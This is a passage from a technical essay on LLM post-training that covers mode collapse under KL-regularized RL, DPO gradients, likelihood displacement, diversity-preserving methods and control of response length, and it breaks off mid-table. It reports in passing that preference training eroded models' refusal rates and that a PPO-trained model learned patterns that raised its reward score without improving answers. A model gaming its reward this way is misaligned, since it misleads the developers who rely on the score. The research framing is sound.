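GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that common settings specify an optimum with one dominant mode, so a model may lose variety because training has worked as intended. One mode dominates when β is small and rewards differ, or when rewards are equal but the reference model strongly favors one good answer. The 2026 ICLR version attributes the loss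 of variety to the objective itself, regardless of the optimization algorithm.

Both results can be true because a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. The table shows the optimum when puns score 0.1 above the rest. It includes forward KL, which some developers use hoping to cover more modes.

| β | Reverse KL: share of A | Share of D | Effective modes | Forward KL: share of A | Share of D | Effective modes |
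|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 2.15 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 2.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 1.42 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 1.66 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 1.26 |
| 0.001 | nearly 1 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.00 | 0.994 | 0.001 | 1.01 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used weight for the KL penalty. With reverse KL at that weight, absurd one-liners still have a positive probability, as the proof requires, but it is too small for anyone ever to see one. Juneja and colleagues also trained with weak settings, 0.01 each for the KL penalty and an added entropy bonus. At the optimum for those settings, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model but their expected rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward would be 148 times as likely as the other.

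Forward KL has a different optimum, β × p_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rare modes shrink much more slowly than under reverse KL, but the distribution still narrows. More variety is also not always useful. In the mathematics experiments in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better than forward KL, probably because forward KL kept more uncertainty than the problems needed.

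### How training can narrow a model beyond the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model to answer with either 1 or 2, giving both answers a reward of 1. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs produced only one of the numbers by the end of training. Most settled on 1, which was more likely from the start. The optimum keeps the original ratio between the numbers, so it cannot explain why some runs settled on 2. Something in the training process must also have reduced variety.

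Variety may be lost because the model cannot represent the optimum exactly. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the target, which makes a model concentrate on some of the target's likely regions and neglect others. But GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this matters only for a model too limited to match the target, since a flexible one would reach the same target by minimizing KL in either direction.

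*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a limited model and predicts that a small β favors collapse. Suppose training can reach only two models. One is varied, gives valid answers 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.2 from the reference model. The other repeats one safe answer, is valid 99% of the time and has a divergence of 2. Their scores are 0.95 − 0.2β and 0.99 − 2β, so the repetitive model wins whenever β is below about 0.022. All valid answers earn the same reward, but the varied model is slightly less accurate, and a weak KL penalty does not make up the difference.

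The order in which probabilities change is another possible cause. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study training on average reward alone. In their simplified model, each response's logit changes at the rate

p(y) × ( r(y) − average reward ).

The probability p(y) appears because the model samples common responses more often and so reinforces them more often. Suppose two correct methods always earn the same reward and start with probabilities of 60% and 30%, while errors have the remaining 10%. Solving the equations shows that the ratio between the methods grows from 2:1 to about 4:1 by the time errors have fallen to 1%, and to about 10:1 at 0.1%.

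Sinha and colleagues describe this collapse as independent of regularization, but their proof covers only the reward term. With exact updates and enough time, a KL penalty would pull the ratio back to 2:1. In practice it may not, because real training uses a limited number of samples and stops early, and a small β makes the pull weak.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO uses the same optimum without training a reward model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Solving the tilt formula for the reward, as above, and subtracting the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's cancels Z. This leaves the margin

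m = β × [ log( p_new(chosen)/p_ref(chosen) ) − log( p_new(rejected)/p_ref(rejected) ) ],

and the loss is −log σ(m). Differentiating it gives

gradient = −β × σ(−m) × [ ∇ log p_new(chosen) − ∇ log p_new(rejected) ].

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the two log-probabilities apart. The factor σ(−m) starts at 0.5 and shrinks slowly as the margin grows. At β = 0.1, it falls to 0.1 only after the ratio between the two probabilities has changed by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion.

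The tilt describes the model DPO would reach with enough comparisons and a perfect fit. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO satisfies the KL constraint only at that optimum. The loss does not directly penalize the model for moving away from the reference during training, which can make DPO over-fit more easily than PPO.

The loss also depends only on the two responses in each pair. In the earlier joke example, the loss dropped to 0.640 when the probability of puns rose to 0.6 and that of anecdotes (C) fell to 0.1. The loss would be the same if puns fell to 0.03 and anecdotes to 0.005. The other two kinds of joke would then have 96.5% of the probability, although no rater had compared them with anything.

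### How a chosen response loses probability

Preference training can lower the probability of the chosen responses, an effect called likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens. If training could adjust each token's logit separately, a DPO step on one pair of single-token responses would raise the chosen token's logit, lower the rejected token's and leave the others unchanged, so the chosen response would always gain probability. But a language model calculates its logits from a shared internal vector, called a hidden embedding, and changing that vector moves all the logits at once.

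A simplified model with one number per answer shows the effect. Suppose the model represents "Yes" as +1, "No" as −1 and "Never" as −1.5, and calculates each logit by multiplying that number by a hidden value h and adding a constant. A developer trains it to prefer "No" to "Never":

1. The gradient pushes h in the direction of the chosen number minus the rejected one, which is −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5. Training therefore increases h.
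2. If h rises by 2, the logit of "No" falls by 2 and that of "Never" falls by 3. "No" has gained on "Never", so the DPO loss falls.
3. The logit of "Yes" rises by 2, because its number points in the same direction as the push.
4. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become 0.13, 0.003 and 0.86.

The probability moves to responses that lie in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one, even if they mean the opposite of both. The effective number of modes falls only from 1.36 to 1.31 in this example, so measuring only variety would not reveal the reversal.

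Razin and colleagues found the same reversal in real models. They trained three models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers, and averaged the largest fall in the chosen token's probability over ten prompts. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "Yes". In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because most of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

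For longer responses, the researchers add up each response's hidden embeddings and compare the two sums. Their similarity score, CHES, is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They trained models on separate subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. The probability of chosen responses fell more on subsets with higher scores, and it rose on the lowest-scoring subsets. Comparing the wording of the two responses did not predict the effect.

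Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues generated pairs of responses to unsafe prompts and trained two models to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal relative to a very similar one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but increased refusals less than filtering did. However, filtering discards most of the data, and its benefit disappeared once the researchers kept more than about 15% of the pairs.

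### Why repeating a small set of pairs makes this worse

A pair labelled only once looks like a unanimous preference. In the earlier example of typicality bias, raters preferred puns to knock-knock jokes (B) in 54% of comparisons. With many labels in both directions, DPO's loss is lowest at the margin m where σ(m) = 0.54. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a pun over a knock-knock joke by about 5, a large effect for such a weak preference. If the set contains only one label, in favor of the pun, no finite margin minimizes the loss, and every further pass widens the margin.

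A small set also leaves out more kinds of response. Pairs that compare puns with anecdotes do not determine what happens to knock-knock jokes or one-liners. Repeating those pairs adds no information about the missing kinds, but it moves the shared weights further in the same direction, which increases displacement.

Repetition is a greater danger than small dataset size. Razin and colleagues show that training on one pair can cause displacement, but they also cite earlier experiments in which adding more pairs made it worse. Their theory allows this, since an update on one pair can lower the probability of another pair's chosen response. Their subsets of 512 pairs had very different effects, so the choice of pairs matters as well as the number.

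Stopping after fewer passes limits the problem, as it does in SFT. Another option is a loss with a finite target, such as identity preference optimization (IPO), which Raheja and Pochhi describe as penalizing the squared distance between the margin and 1. The loss then stops rewarding a larger margin once it reaches 1, but at β = 0.1 a margin of 1 still means changing the odds by a factor of about 22,000. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too.

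### Measured losses of variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of SFT and RLHF. It found that RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than SFT models but produced much less varied outputs on several measures, according to *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The early OpenAI models seemed to show the opposite, losing more variety after SFT, so which method reduces variety more depends on the data and the amount of training.

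Shen and colleagues trained models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters with PPO, and the entropy of responses, a measure of their variety, fell continuously during training. In an initial run with six million prompts, test scores peaked at around 3,500 steps and then declined. Many responses that the reward model scored highly were worse than the reference responses, because the language model had learned patterns that raised the score without improving the answer.

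They then kept only the 10% of new prompts on which the model had scored lowest, and trained on programming and mathematics before other tasks. Compared with ordinary PPO, this gave higher entropy for creative writing and role-play and lower entropy for mathematics and programming. It also raised overall test scores by 1.1 to 1.4 points. The comparison combined both changes, so it does not show how much each contributed to the entropy changes. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse scores than keeping 10%.

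Lost variety can also reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a checker supplies the rewards, pass@k often falls as pass@1 rises. DPO can reduce variety too, as it did in the Olmo 3 study.

### Changing the pairs

One way to keep variety is to change which response counts as chosen. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, introduced the DivPO method mentioned earlier. From several responses to a prompt, DivPO takes a rare good one as the chosen response and a common poor one as the rejected response. The DPO loss stays the same, but training now favors rarity as well as quality.

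Suppose puns, knock-knock jokes and anecdotes are all good enough, absurd one-liners are not, and the developer samples four jokes per prompt. Only 34% of prompts produce a one-liner to reject, so the rest give no usable pair. In the usable pairs, the chosen response is an anecdote 51% of the time, a knock-knock joke 39% and a pun 11%. Ordinary best-of-4 selection would choose a pun 87% of the time.

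The rule can overcorrect, because a fixed set of these pairs keeps pushing the model towards anecdotes even after they have become common. Sampling new responses and measuring rarity again after each round would prevent this, but takes more compute. The method also depends heavily on the quality threshold. If the threshold is too low, the rarest responses that pass may be rare because they are odd or slightly wrong.

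### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

The KL penalty combines two terms. One rewards the model's entropy, and the other rewards it for choosing responses that the reference model finds likely. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), give these terms separate weights. If α is the weight on entropy and β the weight on the reference term, the optimum is proportional to

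p_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp( r(y)/α ).

When α equals β, this is the ordinary tilt. In the joke example with puns scoring 0.1 higher, setting both to 0.05 leaves 1.42 effective modes, while raising only α to 0.1 leaves 2.58. Raising only α also changes the proportions among equally good answers, which adjusting β alone cannot do. The ratio between the two correct methods would fall from 90 to 1 to about 9.5 to 1.

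Doubling α while β stays the same has the same effect on the optimum as sampling whole responses at a temperature of 2. This makes every unlikely response more likely, including bad ones. A garbled answer that was a million times less likely than a good one with the same reward would be only a thousand times less likely. There are far more ways to write a garbled answer than a good one, so the reward has to be accurate enough to exclude the garbled ones.

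### Changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a more selective correction called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for good responses and picks as the anchor z the good one that the reference model finds most likely. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β × log( p_ref(z)/p_ref(y) ).

The extra reward exactly cancels the reference model's preference among good responses. If all four jokes are good and β is 0.1, the reward for absurd one-liners is 0.1 × ln 4 (about 0.14) higher than for puns, and the optimum gives each kind a probability of 0.25. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced both numbers almost equally often.

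They also trained Qwen3-1.7B, another small model, on user requests and tested it on creative prompts. GRPO and RLOO are common reinforcement learning algorithms that compare several responses to the same prompt. Higher numbers are better in every column. The number of distinct responses has a standard error of about 0.25.

| Training | Reward used in training | Reward from a second model | Distinct responses | Variety in meaning |
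|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA scored slightly lower than RLOO on the training reward but higher on the second reward model. The evidence on variety is mixed. Ordinary training barely reduced the number of distinct responses, so MARA had little to restore there, and it did not recover the variety in meaning that was lost. MARA also spreads probability over complete texts rather than kinds of answer. Since there are many more acceptable long texts than short ones, an even spread would put most of the probability on long texts.

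As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome. Suppose a model samples eight correct solutions, six by one method and two by another. The first six each get a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and the other two each get 1/0.25, or 4. This cancels the advantage common outcomes get from being sampled more often. Without a KL penalty, the model settles on giving each outcome a probability proportional to its original reward.

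Sinha and colleagues added the scaling to GRPO and tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with a known, finite set of valid answers. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that each trained model found within the same number of samples. FlowRL is an earlier method also designed to match probabilities to rewards.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
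| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean programs | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These gains are large, but they depend on the settings. On causal graphs, the result ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 combinations of group size and lower limit on the estimated frequency, and the table shows the best of these. Small groups make the frequency estimates crude, and rare outcomes can get extreme rewards in large groups. The method also does not work directly with versions of PPO that use a learned estimate of future reward.

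This scaling is harder to apply to open-ended text. If all eight stories in a group have different wording, each has a frequency of one in eight and the scaling treats them equally. The developer first has to sort them into modes, for example by plot. Even then, the model can repeat itself within a mode. In a grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the model reached both goals but used only a few of the possible paths.

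Probabilities proportional to rewards can also preserve too many poor answers. If the four kinds of joke have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the model learns to produce them with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It keeps 3.33 effective modes, but one joke in ten is of the worst kind. Adding a constant to every reward would make the probabilities more even, although it would not change the optimum under an ordinary KL penalty. A developer who uses inverse scaling should therefore give a reward of zero to responses that the model ought to stop producing.

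## How supervised data sets the length of responses

SFT affects length directly, because a model learns to predict the token that ends a response the same way it learns any other token. If the preferred responses all have similar lengths, the model may lose the ability to write much shorter or longer ones.

### How a model stops

A response ends when the program draws a special end token. This token competes with every other token in the vocabulary at each position. If h_t is its probability at position t, the chance that a response continues past position t is

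(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_t).

If the chance of stopping is 1% at every token, the average response length is 1/0.01, or 100 tokens, counting the end token. About half of the responses end within 69 tokens, and 13% are longer than 200 tokens. In real text, the stopping chance is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and much higher after a closing line.

Some share of the training responses that reach a given point end there, and SFT teaches the model that share. If a developer takes responses that follow the 1% rule and deletes every one longer than 200 tokens, the remaining responses have the stopping chances shown in the table.

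| Position | 1 | 100 | 150 | 190 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| None over 200 tokens | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 9.6% | 100% |

The average length falls from 100 tokens to 69, so the 200-token cap shortens ordinary responses as well as long ones. The training data has no examples past token 200, so the model's chance of stopping there depends on how it generalizes.

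A real model's predictions also depend on the prompt and the text so far, so it could learn to stop when an answer is complete, regardless of length. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman et al., 2020) found that position matters too. The study trained some networks to predict the end token and others without it, then made both kinds generate sequences of the correct length. On a task of closing brackets, the networks trained without the end token performed well on sequences ten times longer than any in training. The networks trained with it tracked position unnecessarily, or got stuck in a few internal states once the end token had become the most likely choice.

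### The LongWriter experiment

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the length of responses in supervised data explained a limit they had seen in eight language models. The models could read very long texts, but none wrote much more than 2,000 words, even when asked for 10,000. The researchers used GLM-4-9B, a base model that can handle 128,000 tokens of text, and 180,000 chat examples. They made three training sets from these examples, removing responses above a different maximum length for each.

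| Longest response in training | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The 500-word cap removed more than a quarter of the examples, and probably some kinds of task entirely, so it changed more than length. The other two sets make a cleaner comparison because they differ by only about 3,400 examples, yet the longest output doubled.

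To get longer examples, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o plan a text and then write it one paragraph at a time. This produced 6,000 responses of 2,000 to 32,000 words, which they added to the 180,000 chat examples. Models trained on the combined data could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words.

But training on long responses was not enough by itself to make a model write at length. In another run, Bai and colleagues took 6,000 long texts from pretraining data and had a model write an instruction to fit each one. The model trained on these pairs still wrote less than a third of the requested length when asked for more than 4,000 words. The researchers blame messy web text and instructions unlike those of real users.

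### How much long data is needed, and what it costs

A few hundred good examples can be enough to teach a model to follow length requests. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs*, found that 70.9% of the prompts in the LongWriter data set stated no length. Other prompts stated a length that the response missed. One, for example, asked for 50,000 words and had a response of about 16,000. Removing both kinds left 666 examples. They mixed these with about 13,000 general ones and trained the chat version of GLM-4-9B, which scored 77.4 out of 100 for following length requests, compared with 78.6 for the original LongWriter model. Their training used less than 4% as many examples as LongWriter's, counting repeats, but it started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

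Bai and colleagues also argued that training on responses from existing models could not raise the limit. Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, raised it by having a model expand the first half of its own response. The model then used that expansion as a guide for rewriting the whole response at about twice the length. After three rounds of expanding and retraining, average length rose from about 1,000 words to 8,000.

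The extra text can be poor. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 100-section tasks several times. The 8-billion-parameter LongWriter model averaged 6,320 words against a target of 20,000, with a standard deviation of 2,866. It wrote more than any other model tested but scored lowest for story content. Its least stable outputs mostly stopped early or fell into repetitive loops.

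Preventing a model from stopping lengthens its output without training. When Quan and colleagues did this by setting a minimum number of tokens, human ratings fell sharply beyond 2,000 words. A study by He and colleagues blocked the end token until the last section, but also raised the probability of the next heading whenever a section was long enough. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 15,651 words, up from 445, and kept its score for story content. The end token was therefore an immediate cause of the short outputs, but the model also had to be steered from one section to the next. The study lists bias in the lengths of training data among the possible causes, along with limits on how models handle distant positions.

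A fine-tuned model can also write responses longer than any in its training set. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 human-written stories of 1,000 to 4,000 words. The model then wrote roughly 6,000 to 9,000 words regardless of the requested length, and the quality of its stories collapsed. Qwen3.5-9B could already write long stories before this training, and the new set contained no examples of how to end a story after 4,000 words.

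### Long output in 2025 and 2026

*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) found that most models still stopped at about 3,000 tokens in early 2025. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested 26 models and found that most followed short length requests reasonably well but did much worse beyond a certain length. Almost none reached the maximum output length their developers advertised. Models that reason before answering did better than models built for long text.

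Newer models can write much longer texts than older ones. In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), essays that GPT-5 wrote in several parts averaged about 313,000 characters, compared with about 28,000 for the older GPT-4o-mini.

Rajendhran and colleagues measured how closely models follow requests for stories of different lengths. The table gives the actual length divided by the requested length, so 1 is a perfect match. LongWriter-Zero, a successor to LongWriter, was trained by reinforcement learning.

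| Model | 1,000–2,000 words | 3,000–4,000 | 6,000–8,000 | 8,000–12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.26 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after SFT on stories | 3.98 | 2.42 | 1.24 | 0.91 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 2.55 | 2.98 | 1.32 | 1.03 |

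None of these models still has the old 2,000-word limit, but some write far less than requested when asked for long stories. Coming close to the requested length doesn't guarantee a good story. Qwen3.5-9B's quality score fell from 40.9 on the shortest requests to −11.8 on the longest, on a scale where human stories average 68.7.

### When the preferred responses are short

Fine-tuning on a set of short preferred responses can make a model too brief on tasks that need long answers. Suppose a model writing a report that needs ten paragraphs has a 5% chance of stopping after each one. It reaches the tenth paragraph 63% of the time. A developer then trains it on customer-service replies of one or two paragraphs, which also makes it more likely to stop early when writing reports. If the chance of stopping after each paragraph rises to 30%, only 4% of reports reach the tenth.

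The closest test is the LongWriter experiment, in which one model was trained on responses capped at 500 words. That model wrote less on average at every requested length, from 500 words to 4,000. Brevity can also make answers shallower. The LongWriter model scored 18 percentage points lower for breadth and depth when it was trained without the 6,000 long examples.

Long training responses make a model's outputs longer. *π²* (2026) fine-tuned models on worked solutions with a median length of 1,480 tokens. The models' outputs became consistently longer, and one model's output lengths closely matched those of the teacher that had written its training data. Some answers were needlessly wordy.

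### Varied lengths and explicit requests

Each type of task in the training set should have responses of several lengths. If every email has 100 words and every report has 1,000, the model can predict length from the task alone, so training doesn't teach it to use a request such as "in 300 words". If emails range from 50 to 300 words and reports from 300 to 3,000, the request helps the model predict length.

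The simplest way to add length requests is to measure each response and write its length into the prompt. Quan and colleagues used a language model for this and varied the wording, so a response of 620 words could go with "about 600 words", "between 500 and 700 words", "more than 600 words" or "fewer than 650 words". They found that earlier long-writing datasets gave much worse results without suitable length requests, so they added requests to those datasets too before comparing methods.

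Length requests are also useful when the training responses are short. If the prompts ask for one or two sentences, the model can learn to link brevity to that instruction. Some prompts should still have no length request, since users often don't give one, and the responses to those prompts should be as long as the task needs.

SFT on such examples makes the right length more likely but doesn't enforce it. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), a fine-tuned model wrote 253 descriptions that exceeded a 40-word limit. In 92% of them, the model had finished a sentence when the description was within the allowed range of 30 to 40 words, but it kept writing. Stopping there might have left out something else the prompt required.

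### Averaging the loss by token or by response

How developers average the loss also affects response length. Token averaging adds up the loss on every token in a batch and divides by the number of tokens. Response averaging first finds the mean loss for each response, then averages those means.

Suppose a batch has one response of 100 tokens with a mean loss of 2 and another of 900 tokens with a mean loss of 1.

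| Method | Batch loss | Weight of the long response | Weight of one token, short response | Weight of one token, long response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By token | 1.1 | 90% | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| By response | 1.5 | 50% | 1/200 | 1/1,800 |

The way the loss is averaged affects how often the model learns to stop. Suppose two responses to the same prompt are identical for the first 100 tokens, then one ends and the other continues to token 900. Averaging over all tokens gives the two examples equal weight at the point where the short one ends, so the loss is lowest when the model stops there half the time. Averaging within each response first gives the short example nine times the weight of the long one at that point, so the loss is lowest when the model stops there 90% of the time.

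Bai and colleagues found that response averaging gave worse results on long outputs, so they averaged by token, as did Chen, Wang and colleagues. With token averaging, however, a few long responses can dominate training. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), which trains a model on examples whose lengths differ by up to a factor of 100, reports both problems and uses a weighting between the two. One compromise is to weight each response by the square root of its length, which would give 75% of the total weight to the long response above.

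Token averaging also works badly when one part of a response is much longer than another. For models that write long reasoning before a short answer, *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) averages the loss over the reasoning and the answer separately and weights the two averages equally, because an earlier study by the same team got better results from balancing them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the choice of averaging also affects length in reinforcement learning.

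### Checking that the model obeys a length request

A model can get a high length score without following the requested length. The score used by Bai and colleagues is 100 for an exact match and falls steadily to zero at four times the requested length or one-third of it. A model that always writes 2,000 words, whatever the request, would score 67 when asked for 1,000 words, 100 for 2,000 and 50 for 4,000, an average of 72.

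A better measure is how much the output grows as the requested length increases. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the slope is 1 if doubling the requested length doubles the output, and 0 if the requested length has no effect. The midpoints of the shortest and longest ranges in the story table give slopes of about 1.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.2 for Qwen3.5-9B after SFT.

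Testing length control on a single range can be misleading. Rajendhran and colleagues found that LongWriter-Zero's median story had 10,990 words when they asked for 2,000 to 3,000, and 10,863 when they asked for 8,000 to 12,000. Its nearly perfect ratio of 1.03 on the longest requests is therefore not evidence that it adjusts length to the request. In a typical story, 58% of the lines were exact copies of earlier ones, although Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, had penalized repetition in training because a model can reach a target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs.

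A small spread in length among repeated responses to one request can also be misleading. He et al. describe a model that looked stable because it always stopped at around 900 words, although the target was 16,000. The test should also include lengths that never occurred in the training prompts, and prompts with no length request. If responses to prompts with no length request have become much longer or shorter since fine-tuning, the model's default length has changed, even if it follows length requests better.

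## Controlling length when training on pairs and rewards

DPO and reinforcement learning often make a model's responses much longer than the ones people preferred. Raters and reward models tend to favor long responses, and training amplifies this preference. The DPO loss also sums changes in log-probability over every token, so a response's length affects how much it influences the loss.

### How a slight preference for length grows

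*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the growth in response length during RLHF, linked it to preference data that favored longer responses. Park, Rafailov and colleagues point out in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that the growth far exceeds the bias in the data. In Anthropic's HH dialogues, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet after DPO training on these pairs, a small model, Pythia 2.8B, gave answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. Lower values of β gave longer answers.

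The optimum under a KL penalty shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference model has a 1% chance of stopping at each token, so its responses average 100 tokens. Suppose also that raters choosing between two equally good responses pick the one that is 100 tokens longer 51.2% of the time, which corresponds to a reward of 0.05 per 100 tokens. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies a response's probability by exp(0.005) for each token, and the average length rises to 199 tokens. At β = 0.05, it rises to nearly 20,000. Real raters stop favoring longer responses long before that, but a bias too weak to notice in individual ratings can still double the average length.

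Automatic judges have the same bias. Park and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 compared several 13-billion-parameter models with an older OpenAI model. The models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their responses. Better models may also give fuller answers, so bias may not explain all of that correlation.

### The length term in the DPO margin

The DPO margin compares the log-ratios of two responses, and each log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Let n_w and n_l be the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses, and let r_w and r_l be the average change in log-probability per token since the start of training. The margin is then

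m = β × ( n_w r_w − n_l r_l ).

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, split it into two parts:

m/β = r̄ × (n_w − n_l) + (r_w − r_l) × n̄,

where r̄ is the average of r_w and r_l, and n̄ is the average of the two lengths. The length term, r̄ × (n_w − n_l), depends on how much longer the chosen response is. The per-token term, (r_w − r_l) × n̄, depends on how much more each of its tokens has gained.

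Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and every token in both has gained 0.01 in log-probability. The per-token term is zero, but the length term is 0.01 × 200 = 2. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.2 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598. If both responses had 200 tokens, the same gains would leave the loss at 0.693.

Because of the length term, the loss can fall even when the rejected response gains more per token than the chosen one. If the chosen response gains 0.008 per token and the rejected one 0.012, the per-token term is −0.8, but the length term is still 2, so m/β is 1.2 and the loss falls.

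A uniform gain also makes the model favour longer responses. A gain of 0.01 per token makes the 300-token response 20 times as likely as before and the 100-token response only 2.7 times as likely, so the odds of the long one over the short one rise by a factor of 7.4.

These effects reverse when the average change is negative. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses (see the earlier section on pairs). If every token loses 0.01, m/β is −2 when the chosen response is the longer one and +2 when it is the shorter one. The model can then reduce the loss on pairs with a short chosen response by making both responses less likely, while pairs with a long chosen response look unlearned and get more weight in the next update. Adding over tokens therefore does not always favor long responses. The direction of the effect depends on the sign of the average change and on which response in each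 pair is longer.

Kim and colleagues interpret the per-token term as "quality-driven", but it can also depend on response length. One word can decide whether an answer is right. If the log-probability of that word rises by 3 and nothing else changes, the average change per token is 0.01 in a 300-token response and 0.03 in a 100-token one, although the improvement is the same.

### Is DPO already length-normalized?

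The DPO objective is not length-normalized in general, although Djuhera and colleagues describe it as "inherently length-normalized". The formula for the margin does not divide by length, and their description holds only at the very start of training. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, a 300-token response has a total of −300 and a 100-token response has a total of −100. Subtracting the reference model's totals removes that difference, so both log-ratios start at zero. Once the model changes, the changes in log-probability add up over tokens.

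*SimPO* (2024) draws the same distinction. It describes DPO as implicitly normalized by the reference model, but warns that a model may still exploit a length bias in the data and give long sequences too much probability. Djuhera and colleagues themselves trained with an explicitly length-normalized version of the loss, which they would not have needed if ordinary DPO were already length-normalized.

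### Changing the loss or the pairs

Length-normalized DPO replaces each sum with an average, so the margin becomes β × (r_w − r_l). Each token in a 300-token response therefore has a third of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. Averages are much smaller than sums, so this loss needs a larger β, and Djuhera and colleagues mostly used 5.

Park and colleagues keep the sums but subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Deriving the DPO loss from this new objective adds

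α × (n_w − n_l)

to the margin. The plus sign may look odd for a penalty. It works because the loss treats length as having already explained part of the rater's choice, so the model has less left to learn from a pair with a long chosen response.

SamPO, another method from 2024, randomly samples the same number of tokens from each response and ignores the rest. For the 300-token and 100-token responses, it would use 100 tokens from each. The sampling adds some noise, but each sampled token keeps its full weight.

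The table compares these losses on the same two responses, after every token in both has gained 0.01. The weight, σ(−m), scales the pair's gradient. β is 5 for the length-normalized loss and 0.1 for the others.

| Loss | Margin if the long response is chosen | Weight | Margin if the short response is chosen | Weight |
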